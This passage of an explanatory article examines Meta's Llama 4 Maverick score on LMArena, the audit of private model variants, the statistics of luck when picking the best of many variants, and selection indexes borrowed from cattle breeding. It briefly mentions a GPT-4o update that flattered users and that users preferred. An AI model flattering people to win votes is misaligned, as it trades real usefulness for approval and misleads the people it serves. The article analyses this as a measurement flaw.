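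Length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. Arena's style control moved the experimental model from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. The rest could come from stylistic features that the correction does not measure, such as emoticons and a chatty tone, or from better answers.

The advertised score came from a different variant of Maverick, but the rank of 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. Many scores on the leaderboard were very close, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on a broader index of ability.

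A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize the open version. Customization may be a good reason to release a plainer model, since a company building its own product on Maverick may not want emoticons in every answer. But releasing a plainer model than the one tested also makes the score of 1417 a poor guide for those developers. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

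Meta also faced a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this and said quality was uneven because services were still setting the models up. Some early results were unreliable. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it started accepting answers in another format. But set-up problems can't explain the Arena result, because the model Meta submitted there was different from the ones it released.

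Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had almost no involvement in the project, so his remark is weak evidence about the other benchmarks. Meta's own announcement is enough to establish that it used a different model for Arena.

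### Whether Meta broke a rule

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preferences, and promised to update its own rules.

The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken any rule. This seems too generous, at least to Arena. In March 2024, LMSYS had limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use through open weights, a public API or a service. After the controversy, LMArena insisted that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

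The experimental Maverick does not appear to qualify under the rule. Meta's chat apps used Llama 4, and an app counts as a service. But Gabriel described this version as one Meta had "experimented with", not one it was offering to the public. If the rule did exclude this version, Arena failed to enforce the rule, since Arena decides what appears on its leaderboard.

Arena later required any model listed before its release to match the released version. Under that rule, Meta would have had to either release the experimental version or give up the listing.

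### How the audit counted private variants

A few weeks after the release, researchers led by Cohere, a company that sells its own language models, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 companies and laboratories. Its best-known finding, the 27 private variants from Meta, rests on only 5,864 battles, which the researchers had to collect themselves because Arena appears to remove private models from the data it releases.

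From January to March 2025, a script entered about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, so that it could fairly vote for a tie, and recorded the models' codenames. Arena discards votes when a model identifies itself, so the survey should not have affected any model's score. The researchers attributed a codenamed model to Meta if it consistently answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

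A model's answers about who made it can be wrong. Several models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT were part of an Arena research project, and the researchers reassigned them. Answers from two others identified them as versions of Llama trained by Nvidia, and a company that built on Llama less carefully could leave Meta's name in place. The amount of evidence also varies, with 73 answers naming Meta from "kronus" and one from "unicorn-engine-4". The researchers could not identify the makers of 14 private models.

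"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard. About 500 more battles on the leaderboard for models that read images revealed another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. The paper places all 27 in a single month, but its records show two already active in February, so it is safer to date them between January and March. LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply.

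The researchers could not see the private models' scores or sizes. Meta was developing Scout, Maverick and a much larger model called Behemoth at the time, so its 27 private models may not all have been attempts at the same model. The survey also does not show how Meta chose the experimental Maverick. It happened to cover the weeks before a Meta launch, and the researchers accept that they may have undercounted companies with fewer launches in that period.

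In the summary of a later conference version of the paper, Singh and colleagues do not name Meta, but write that one provider tested 27 variants before "making one model public at the second position". This wording obscures the fact that Meta made the second-placed score public but not the model.

### Who gets the data

Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each company's models had appeared in to estimate that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, 83 *open-weight* models, whose weights people can download under some restrictions, had received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences had received 8.9%.

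LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The audit's two categories of open models together come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Companies get more data if they enter more models. In Cohere's own tests, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three. A company that runs its own API also sees every prompt sent to its models, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's service may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

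Arena also shows some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka's model never exceeded 3.3%. These daily peaks come from samples of only 100 to 152 battles a day. The OpenAI model's peak came one day after the date in its name, when Arena would have wanted votes on it quickly.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable policy for a free website, but it also gives the most data to developers that are already ahead.

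Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

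| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment did not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings across models in general, but that does not guarantee that people would rate these three models as highly as GPT-4o did.

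Still, the gain is too large to be luck, and some advantage on Arena seems likely, partly because visitors repeat prompts. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. MMLU is a weak test of this, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended questions without learning new facts, and its score on a multiple-choice test would then hardly change. A set of conversations from users of another product would have been more informative.

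### Models that stopped appearing

The audit also reports that Arena "silently deprecated" 205 of the 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. The 205 are models that averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. Arena had almost stopped showing them to visitors, so their scores were based on old votes.

The 205 probably include the models that Arena had listed, because the two figures add up to more than the audit's total of 243 models. The audit's removal rates, 80% for the 119 proprietary models and about 88% for the 124 open ones, also give about 205 removals in total. If the listed models are included, Arena dropped roughly 160 models without notice.

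Open-weight and proprietary models differed mainly in how often Arena announced their removal. It had listed about 30% of the proprietary models as retired, but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones. One innocent explanation is that companies switch off their old proprietary models, which forces Arena to retire them formally. In its reply, LMArena did not contest the figures and promised to mark retired models clearly.

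Dropping a model can distort the ranking because the rating formula treats old and new votes alike, even though visitors' prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is excellent in Russian but stopped appearing in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on prompts in other languages. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with a changing mix of tasks and found that retiring one halfway through altered the final order.

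### Cohere's interest and Arena's

Cohere competes with the companies it accuses Arena of favouring. Its researchers disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their open model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. Their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models in Arena's rankings. Arena depends on the companies whose models it ranks.

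Cohere's interest is a good reason to look closely at how the paper presents its findings, such as its use of each company's busiest day, but a weaker reason to doubt its counts of private models. The researchers published every codename with the answers behind each attribution and invited corrections, so Meta or Arena could easily have refuted a false count.

### Three separate charges

Critics often conflate three complaints, any of which could be true without the others: that Meta chose the best of many variants, that it published a score for a model it did not release, and that Arena gave large companies better access.

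The evidence is strongest for the unreleased model's score, since Meta disclosed the facts itself. Even an accurate score would mislead developers, because it belongs to a model they cannot use. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting each company to a few private variants at a time, for example three, but this would not have prevented the problem, because a company could publish an unreleased model's score after testing only one variant.

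The complaint that Meta chose the best of many variants has only partial support. Meta tested many variants, and Arena's rules let it see the results privately, but without the scores outsiders can't show that it picked the highest-scoring one. Choosing a good candidate is also the point of testing. In its first response, quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences. Selection becomes misleading when a company publishes the best variant's score as if it had tested only one, though the two sides disagree about how many points selection adds.

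Large companies got more private tests, battles and data, but the evidence does not show that LMArena turned smaller developers away. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

However, smaller developers may not have known what they could ask for. Singh and colleagues called the private testing of several variants an "unstated policy", and LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Both were partly right. Willison (2024) quoted the site's operators in April 2024 as saying that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, but the rules did not mention testing several variants at once. Cohere learned of this option only after it contacted LMArena in November 2024. An unadvertised option favours companies already in regular contact with the site.

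Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently, which it has not done. Arena instead promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label in Arena's current rules is an improvement because it does not depend on the number of variants tested.

A more modest proposal in the audit, that companies disclose how many private variants they tested, seems the most practical. Disclosure would reveal little about unreleased models, and readers could treat the best score from 27 variants with more caution than the best from two.

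### What competition for rank rewards

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines how leaderboards affect developers more generally. It describes competition as a game in which each developer divides its spending among abilities such as mathematics and coding. A developer's payoff is its average win rate against its rivals, with some abilities counting more than others, minus the cost of its spending.

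If all developers are equally good at turning money into each ability, the game has a stable outcome in which they build the same kind of model. Lasting differences between developers can lead them to specialize. In one example, two developers with opposite strengths compete on two equally important abilities, and each is four times as productive in its stronger ability as in the other. Each spends only on its strength, winning two thirds of the votes there and one third on the other. Neither has a reason to change, because an extra dollar spent on its weakness would add only half as many wins as one spent on its strength.

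Data from Arena and OpenRouter fit a mixture of the two outcomes. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, but kept their particular strengths, and the top of the leaderboard became more crowded. This is mildly reassuring for users who want different models to choose from.

Small gains also matter more when models have similar scores. If ten models lie within 20 points of each other, a variant that gains 10 points can overtake several rivals. The game leaves out the temptation to choose variants for their scores, because its developers can win more votes only by improving a model's abilities.

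A model's rank can also change because of unrelated models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing the Bradley-Terry model with the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them. The two produce equivalent rankings under the usual assumptions.

Suppose visitors prefer model B to model A in 52% of votes, so B ranks first. A third model, C, then joins and loses to A in 80% of votes but to B in only 65%. If every pair gets the same number of votes, A now wins 64% of its battles and B wins 58.5%. A moves into first place, although visitors still prefer B to A in 52% of votes.

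Fleisig and colleagues used public Arena votes and found that extra entries could shift a model's rank, usually by a few places and sometimes by many more. This can happen without bad intent. A company that enters several ordinary models changes which models everyone else's are ranked against, and so does a site that retires old ones.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that no ranking rule solves every problem. It calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. For BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 22 if the leaderboard ranked models by average win rate, but only 13 if it ranked them by average score. A huge gain on one task can raise a model's average score a lot, but under the win-rate rule it can at most put the model ahead of every rival on that task.

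These numbers come from fixed tasks, while Arena uses visitors' own prompts, so they do not apply to Arena. But ranking by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. So even under the kind of rule that best resists training on the test, adding a model can still change the order of the others.

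## How much of the winning candidate's lead is real

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several variants, it selects partly for quality and partly for luck. The winner may have been tested on prompts that suited it or judged by voters who happened to like its answers, and that luck will not carry over to the next test. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even if nobody cheats and each score, taken alone, is a fair estimate. This is called the *winner's curse*.

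### Separating quality from luck

An observed score x is the sum of true quality q and random error e:

x = q + e

True quality here means only the score that a candidate would get with unlimited questions or votes. If quality and error are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, σ². *Repeatability*, written r, is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between candidates and would appear again on a fresh test:

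r = variance of q ÷ (variance of q + variance of e)

This ratio, r, is also the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score. A candidate that scores 10 points above the mean is therefore, on average, 10 × r points above the mean in quality.

*Selection intensity*, written i, is how far the chosen candidate's score lies above the mean of all candidates, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the developer always picks the highest, i depends on the number of candidates. These are its average values:

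| Candidates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The winner's score is on average i × σ above the mean, of which i × r × σ is real and i × (1 − r) × σ is luck.

Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much a herd will improve, with *heritability* in place of repeatability. If a breeder mates sheep that are 10 kg heavier than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.3, their lambs should grow up about 3 kg heavier than average. The other 7 kg came from things the parents do not pass on, such as good pasture.

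A developer can estimate r by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, then dividing the result by the variance of the scores. The five variants in the first section's example scored between 77% and 83%, with a mean of 80%. Their scores have a sample variance of 5, and a standard error of 2 points means an error variance of 4. That leaves a variance of 1 for real differences, so r is about 0.2. The best estimate of the top variant's quality is then 80.6%, not 83%. Five scores are too few to estimate r well, and the true value could easily be zero.

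### An example with 27 variants

On Arena, a model's share of n votes has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points. In an even contest, one percentage point of votes is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000.

Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 private variants differed in quality, so the table covers several possible spreads. The spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, and the last three columns are in rating points.

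| True spread | Votes per variant | r | Winner's lead over the mean | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 0.85 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 83 | 77 | 6 |

Luck contributes most when the variants are nearly equal, because small errors can then decide which one wins. With more votes, the winner's measured lead is smaller but the winner is better. When the spread is 15 points, tripling the votes cuts the measured lead from 37 points to 33 and raises the real part from 24 to 28.

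Testing more variants doesn't always help. If the developer has 27,000 votes to divide among variants whose true spread is 15 points, testing 27 variants with 1,000 votes each gives a real gain of 24 points. Testing 50 variants with 540 votes each gives the same real gain, but the winner's apparent lead rises to 48 points, half of which is luck.

### Why the two sides' figures differ

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Version 2 of their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in the main text but 50 points from 20 variants in an appendix, apparently describing the same chart. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives the chart's result as 100 points from 20 variants. The abstract of the Singh paper's conference version gives no number, so anyone quoting one would need to check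 the latest full text.

LMArena replied that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. The two sides made opposite assumptions about how much the variants differ.

| Estimate | Variants | True spread | Gain | What the gain consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 | About 65 | 100 | Real differences |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 | About 27 | 50 | Real differences |
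| LMArena | 50 | 0 | 11 | Luck |

The spreads of 65 and 27 come from dividing each gain by the matching value of i. Singh and colleagues' simulation drew true ratings from a normal distribution and kept the highest. It included no votes, so none of the gain came from luck in the voting. LMArena was right to object that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, since doubling it would have doubled the gain.

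Arena's simulation used identical models, so any difference between their scores was due to luck. The simple formula gives a slightly higher figure than the simulation, 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points. Ties might explain the difference. If a third of votes were ties and each counted as half a win, the standard error would be 18% smaller and the formula would give just under 12 points.

Much of the argument is about the word "bias". In one calculation, Singh and colleagues assumed 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and called the resulting 56-point gain bias. Their approximation overstates the gain, which is 47 points when calculated exactly. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a real advantage over the average variant. This is why they found that the gain never disappears, however many votes arrive. Arena replied in a note that helping developers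 find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Arena's way of counting is right for judging whether a model is as good as its score, but its figure is too low for many actual cases. LMArena said in its reply that it used to announce scores after 2,000 votes, not 3,000. For 50 identical variants, the simple formula gives 17 points of luck at 2,000 votes and 25 at 1,000, the minimum in Arena's 2026 policy. LMArena also wrote that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is hard to defend when luck alone can add 20 points.

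The real part of the lead also matters to a rival that enters only one model. Suppose company A's variants are on average 20 points worse than company B's. If A tests 10 variants with a true spread of 15 points, and there are enough votes to remove nearly all the luck, its best will be about 23 points above its average. A then finishes about 3 points ahead of B's single, typical entry. A's chosen model is better than B's, but it would be wrong to conclude that A is better at training models.

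### The Aya-Vision experiments

Cohere's researchers also tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that reads images and text, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' models had scores in between.

LMArena replied that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which were plus or minus 27 points for the higher score and about 20 for the lower one (1054 in its account). The intervals overlap, and they imply a standard error of about 17 points for the gap, so the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a third of the time.

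The result is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena said, but that doesn't refute the complaint, because a company that submits a model twice and publishes the higher score is exploiting noise. With errors of this size, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will on average score about 7 points above their true rating. The experiment illustrates the mechanism well, though a single pair can't measure the average benefit. The intervals correspond to only about 600 and 1,200 votes under the simple formula, far fewer than the 3,000 in LMArena's estimate.

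The second experiment compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered strong final candidates. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. If the errors were as large as in the first experiment, two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so some of this gap is probably real. If the true scores of variants generally have a spread of 15 points, the best estimate of the real gap is about 23 points.

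That would be a worthwhile gain from testing one extra variant. But the paper describes 1097 and 1059 as the "extreme ends" of the two models' scores, so the researchers may have chosen a moment when the gap was unusually large. The experiment also can't show whether the higher-scoring version was more useful or just had a style that voters preferred.

### The same effect on fixed benchmarks

Luck also inflates the top scores on benchmarks that don't use human voters. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

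One of these, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 systems entered tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the systems on them, and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and scaled the result to 500 tasks. The leaders' corrected score was 78.3%.

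A correction of 0.9 points is larger than most of the rises in this benchmark's top score in 2025. The top score rose 13 times that year, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9. When the researchers grouped systems whose order the test could not determine, the leading group contained 13 systems.

The correction is also much smaller than the formula for independent errors would give. For 173 equally good systems, i is about 2.7, and the standard error of one score is 1.8 points, so luck would add almost 5 points to the winner's score. But most of the 173 were clearly worse than the leaders and had little chance of winning by luck. They also all attempted the same tasks, so they shared part of the luck, and that part could not affect which one won.

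Xu and colleagues checked their method by using half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the leader and the other half to score it again. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The method needs every candidate's results, so it does not account for variants that developers tested privately and never entered.

### Four ways to correct a winner's score

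The most reliable remedy is to test the winner again with new votes and ignore the old ones. The new score is not inflated, because the new votes played no part in the choice. If the old votes still count, the inflation shrinks only gradually as new votes come in. In the example with 1,000 votes and a true spread of 15 points, luck had added 13 points to the winner's score. After 2,000 new votes, a third of the total is old, so about 4 of those 13 points remain.

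LMArena is therefore right that the effect fades, but companies announce their scores at launch, when the effect is largest. Few readers of the announcement will check the score again after 2,000 more votes. LMArena could fix most of this problem by basing a newly released model's score only on votes cast after the developer chose it.

A developer that can't collect new votes can *shrink* each score toward the mean by multiplying its distance from the mean by r. This would put the winner in the example 24 points above the mean instead of 37. Shrinking can change the order of the variants only if some have more votes than others. For example, if the true spread is 15 points, a variant that leads the mean by 30 points after 500 votes has an estimated real lead of about 14. One that leads by 25 after 3,000 votes has an estimated real lead of about 21, so it is the better choice.

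Shrinking depends on a good estimate of r, which is hard to get from a few variants. Even with 27 variants, a developer whose true r was 0.65 could easily estimate anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Shrinking also requires the losing variants' scores, which outsiders usually don't have.

A developer can also hold back some questions, choose the winner on the rest, and report only its score on the *held-out* questions. But choosing on fewer questions makes the developer more likely to pick the wrong candidate. The held-out set also works properly only once, because if the developer sees a disappointing result and picks another variant, the held-out questions have become part of the selection.

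*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes two designs that limit this kind of reuse from the start. In the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, a leaderboard shows a developer a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the developer can't use small random gains to guide the next change. The *reusable holdout* gives answers based on the training data unless the held-out data give a clearly different result, and adds random noise to conceal the details. Both designs let a developer query the same test more times, but the answers are less informative.

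The last remedy is for developers to publish how many variants they tried. Readers can then limit how much luck could have added to the score on average, even without knowing how much the variants differed, though the score itself stays uncorrected. Luck adds the most when all the variants are equally good, in which case it adds *i* standard errors on average. At 1,000 votes each, that is about 6 points for two variants and 22 for 27. If a model chosen from 27 variants leads its nearest rival by 10 points, readers should not be confident that it is better. A lead of 60 points is too large for this kind of luck to explain.

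The limit is proportional to the standard error, so if a developer reports standard errors half as large as they should be, the true limit for 27 variants is 44 points instead of 22. Developers could also undercount their variants by leaving out those they dropped after a few hundred votes, so the count should include every model that received any votes.

### Why fresh votes can't correct a faulty measure

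A difference can be repeatable without being worth having. If voters prefer flattering answers this month, they will probably prefer them next month too, so a variant's advantage from flattery counts as real in the equations above.

The repeatable part of a score can be divided into usefulness and style. In the example, the true ratings have a spread of 15 points and thus a variance of 225. Suppose that 144 of this comes from how useful the answers are and 81 from style that voters like but that does not help them, and that the two are unrelated. On average, the winner's lead of 37 points then consists of about 15 points of usefulness, 9 of style and 13 of luck. New votes would remove the 13 points of luck and measure the remaining 24 more and more precisely, but more than a third of those 24 points would still be style that does not benefit users.

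Repeating an A/B test on new users doesn't correct a flaw in what the test measures. If OpenAI had repeated its test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the new users would probably have preferred the flattering version again. Only a separate measure, such as a direct test for flattery, would have shown the problem.

### How few votes can change first place

A developer may care more about first place than about the exact score, and first place can depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to drop GPT-4-0125-preview from first place and put another version of GPT-4 there.

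In both votes, that other version unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on Bradley-Terry ratings. If a model has a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss lowers its rating about nine times as much as a win raises it.

The researchers searched for the most damaging votes with an approximation, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly, so the change of leader is certain. However, their search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) studied the same number of Arena votes and found that removing five, or reversing three, would change the leader. Thirty randomly chosen changes hardly affected the overall ranking.

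These are worst cases, and they don't show that anyone manipulated the votes or that the rankings as a whole are meaningless. The two leading versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. For a model with 1,000 votes, one standard error is about 16 extra wins, so a lead that depends on two votes is far too small to mean anything. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test to two neighbouring models, at a rank chosen separately for each dataset. The lower model's confidence interval had to end up entirely above the higher model's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing their order.

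Better questions and judges can make first place more secure. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. The comparison is not entirely fair because MT-bench had only six models, and a smaller field is less likely to have two models nearly tied for first.

When two variants are this close, a developer can safely choose between them on other grounds. If one leads by 5 points and r is 0.65, choosing the other gives up about 3 points on average, or less than half a percentage point of votes. The developer would gain more by choosing whichever is cheaper to run or flatters users less.

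## Combining many measures into one decision with a selection index

A developer that weighs a model's cost or flattery alongside users' votes has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. Breeders have the same problem, because an animal that is good in one trait is often poor in another. Fast-growing pigs have smaller litters, high-yielding cows give milk with less fat, and Merino sheep with more wool have coarser wool (van der Werf, 2005, *Genetic change of multiple traits*).

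Breeders combine several measurements into one score with a *selection index*, a weighted sum whose weights are chosen so that picking the highest total gains the most of what the breeder wants. Applying it to model releases is an illustration, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described their tests but not a formula for combining the scores.

### Three ways to select on several traits

*Multiple Trait Selection*, by Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, describes three classic methods. In *tandem selection*, the breeder improves one trait until it is good enough, then moves to the next. With *independent culling levels*, the breeder sets a minimum for every trait and discards any animal that falls below any of them, however good its other traits. With an index, the breeder ranks the animals by a single total, so a strength in one trait can make up for a weakness in another.

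Fairfield Smith introduced the index for plants in 1936, and Hazel brought it to animal breeding in 1943. In between, Hazel and Lush (1942) compared the three methods for unrelated traits of equal importance. The index gained the most per generation and tandem selection the least. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, extended the comparison to traits that are correlated or differ in importance. These are the index's advantages for two traits when the breeder keeps the best 10% of animals:

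| Traits | Gain over one trait at a time | Gain over a minimum for each |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, equally important | 41% | 10% |
| Unrelated, one three times as important | 5% | 5% |
| Equally important, correlation 0.5 | 15% | 3% |
| Equally important, correlation −0.5 | 100% | 22% |

If one trait matters far more than the other, a breeder can select on it alone and lose little. The index helps most when the traits conflict, because then few animals are good at both, and a breeder has to compare many that are strong in one and weak in the other.

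Young also points out that the method with the largest gain may not be the cheapest, and this applies to developers too. With minimum standards, a developer can stop testing a candidate as soon as it fails one, whereas an index requires every score for every candidate. Developers therefore have good reason to start with minimum standards that are cheap to check and save an index for the last few candidates.

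Tandem selection, which means selecting for one quality at a time, is tempting for a company that responds to the latest complaint it receives. OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering, then two months later set a target for more daily users. When two qualities conflict, selecting for one partly undoes the earlier selection for the other.

### What selection for milk did to dairy cows

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of American Holstein cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg, and the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) draws on unusually good evidence about the cause. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins without selection, under the same conditions as a second group that it selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed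 the same in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trend in both. Management therefore can't have been the main cause of the decline in fertility.

Selecting cows for milk also spread variants that harm fertility, although nobody had selected against fertility. In the regions of the genome that selection had changed, Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known roles in fertility, and variants there that raised milk yield tended to lower the pregnancy rate. This is the same problem as the red marbles in Sober's toy, except that the unwanted trait did a great deal of damage.

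According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, breeders believed, correctly, that selecting hard on milk alone would raise yields fastest. They thought this was safe because better management would make up for any loss of fertility, but it did not. A developer that picks the most popular model and plans to correct its behavior with a system prompt is making a similar assumption.

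The United States had no genetic evaluation of daughters' pregnancy rate until 2003, so for most of those 40 years breeders could not give fertility its proper weight. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it had good data on which GPT-4o update its users preferred but no test for sycophancy.

Fertility has since recovered somewhat. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* attributes part of the genetic improvement to indexes that include fertility. This improvement came even though less than 2% of the variation in the official fertility measures is heritable. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen faster since 2000 than the genetic trend alone would explain, which suggests that better management also contributed.

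The main American dairy index is Net Merit, which government geneticists introduced in 1994. It expresses a cow's genetic worth as lifetime profit in dollars. The 2025 version combines 12 traits and five groups of related traits (Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, 2025).

### How to find the best weights

Suppose that a developer has two scores for each candidate, x₁ and x₂, which measure two true qualities, q₁ and q₂, with some random error. All four are distances from the average candidate. The developer also decides how much each quality is worth, a₁ and a₂. A candidate's true total value is then

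H = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂

The developer never sees H. It can only calculate an index from the scores,

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

and needs the weights b₁ and b₂ that make I the best possible guess at H.

This takes two tables of numbers, or *matrices*. The first, P, has the variance of each measured score on its diagonal and the *covariance* of each pair of scores in its other entries. Covariance is the average product of the two scores' differences from their means. It is positive if candidates that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, and negative if they tend to do badly on it. The second matrix, G, holds the variances and covariances of the true qualities. G stands for "genetic", since breeders care about the part of a trait that animals pass on.

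If random errors are unrelated to the true qualities, the average squared difference between I and H is

b′Pb − 2b′Ga + a′Ga

where a and b are the lists of values and weights, and the mark ′ turns a list on its side so that the multiplication works. The first term is the variance of the index, the last is the variance of the true value, and the middle term subtracts twice the covariance between them. To find the weights with the smallest error, set the slope with respect to b to zero:

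2Pb − 2Ga = 0, so Pb = Ga, and b = P⁻¹Ga

P⁻¹ is the inverse of P, and multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by P. For two measures, Pb = Ga is just a pair of equations:

P₁₁b₁ + P₁₂b₂ = G₁₁a₁ + G₁₂a₂

P₁₂b₁ + P₂₂b₂ = G₁₂a₁ + G₂₂a₂

The right-hand side of each equation is the covariance between one score and the true total value, so it measures how informative that score is about what the developer wants. The left-hand side adjusts for the overlap between the scores. Van der Werf warns that without this adjustment, a breeder tends to count the same information twice.

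Beavis and colleagues, citing Williams's 1962 work, report that the same weights also give the largest expected gain and the best chance of picking the right candidate. If selection intensity is i, the expected gain in true value is i × √(b′Pb).

When the measures are unrelated and each score has a variance of 1, the formula for a measure's weight reduces to b = repeatability × value. A quality worth 2, measured by a test with a repeatability of 0.1, gets a weight of 0.2. A quality worth 1, measured with a repeatability of 0.5, gets 0.5. So a developer that cares most about honesty but tests it badly should choose mostly on other qualities. Van der Werf makes this point about how much cattle eat, which is valuable to know but hard to measure, and so changes slowly under selection. A better test fixes this, while raising the weight on a bad test mainly makes the decision depend more on chance.

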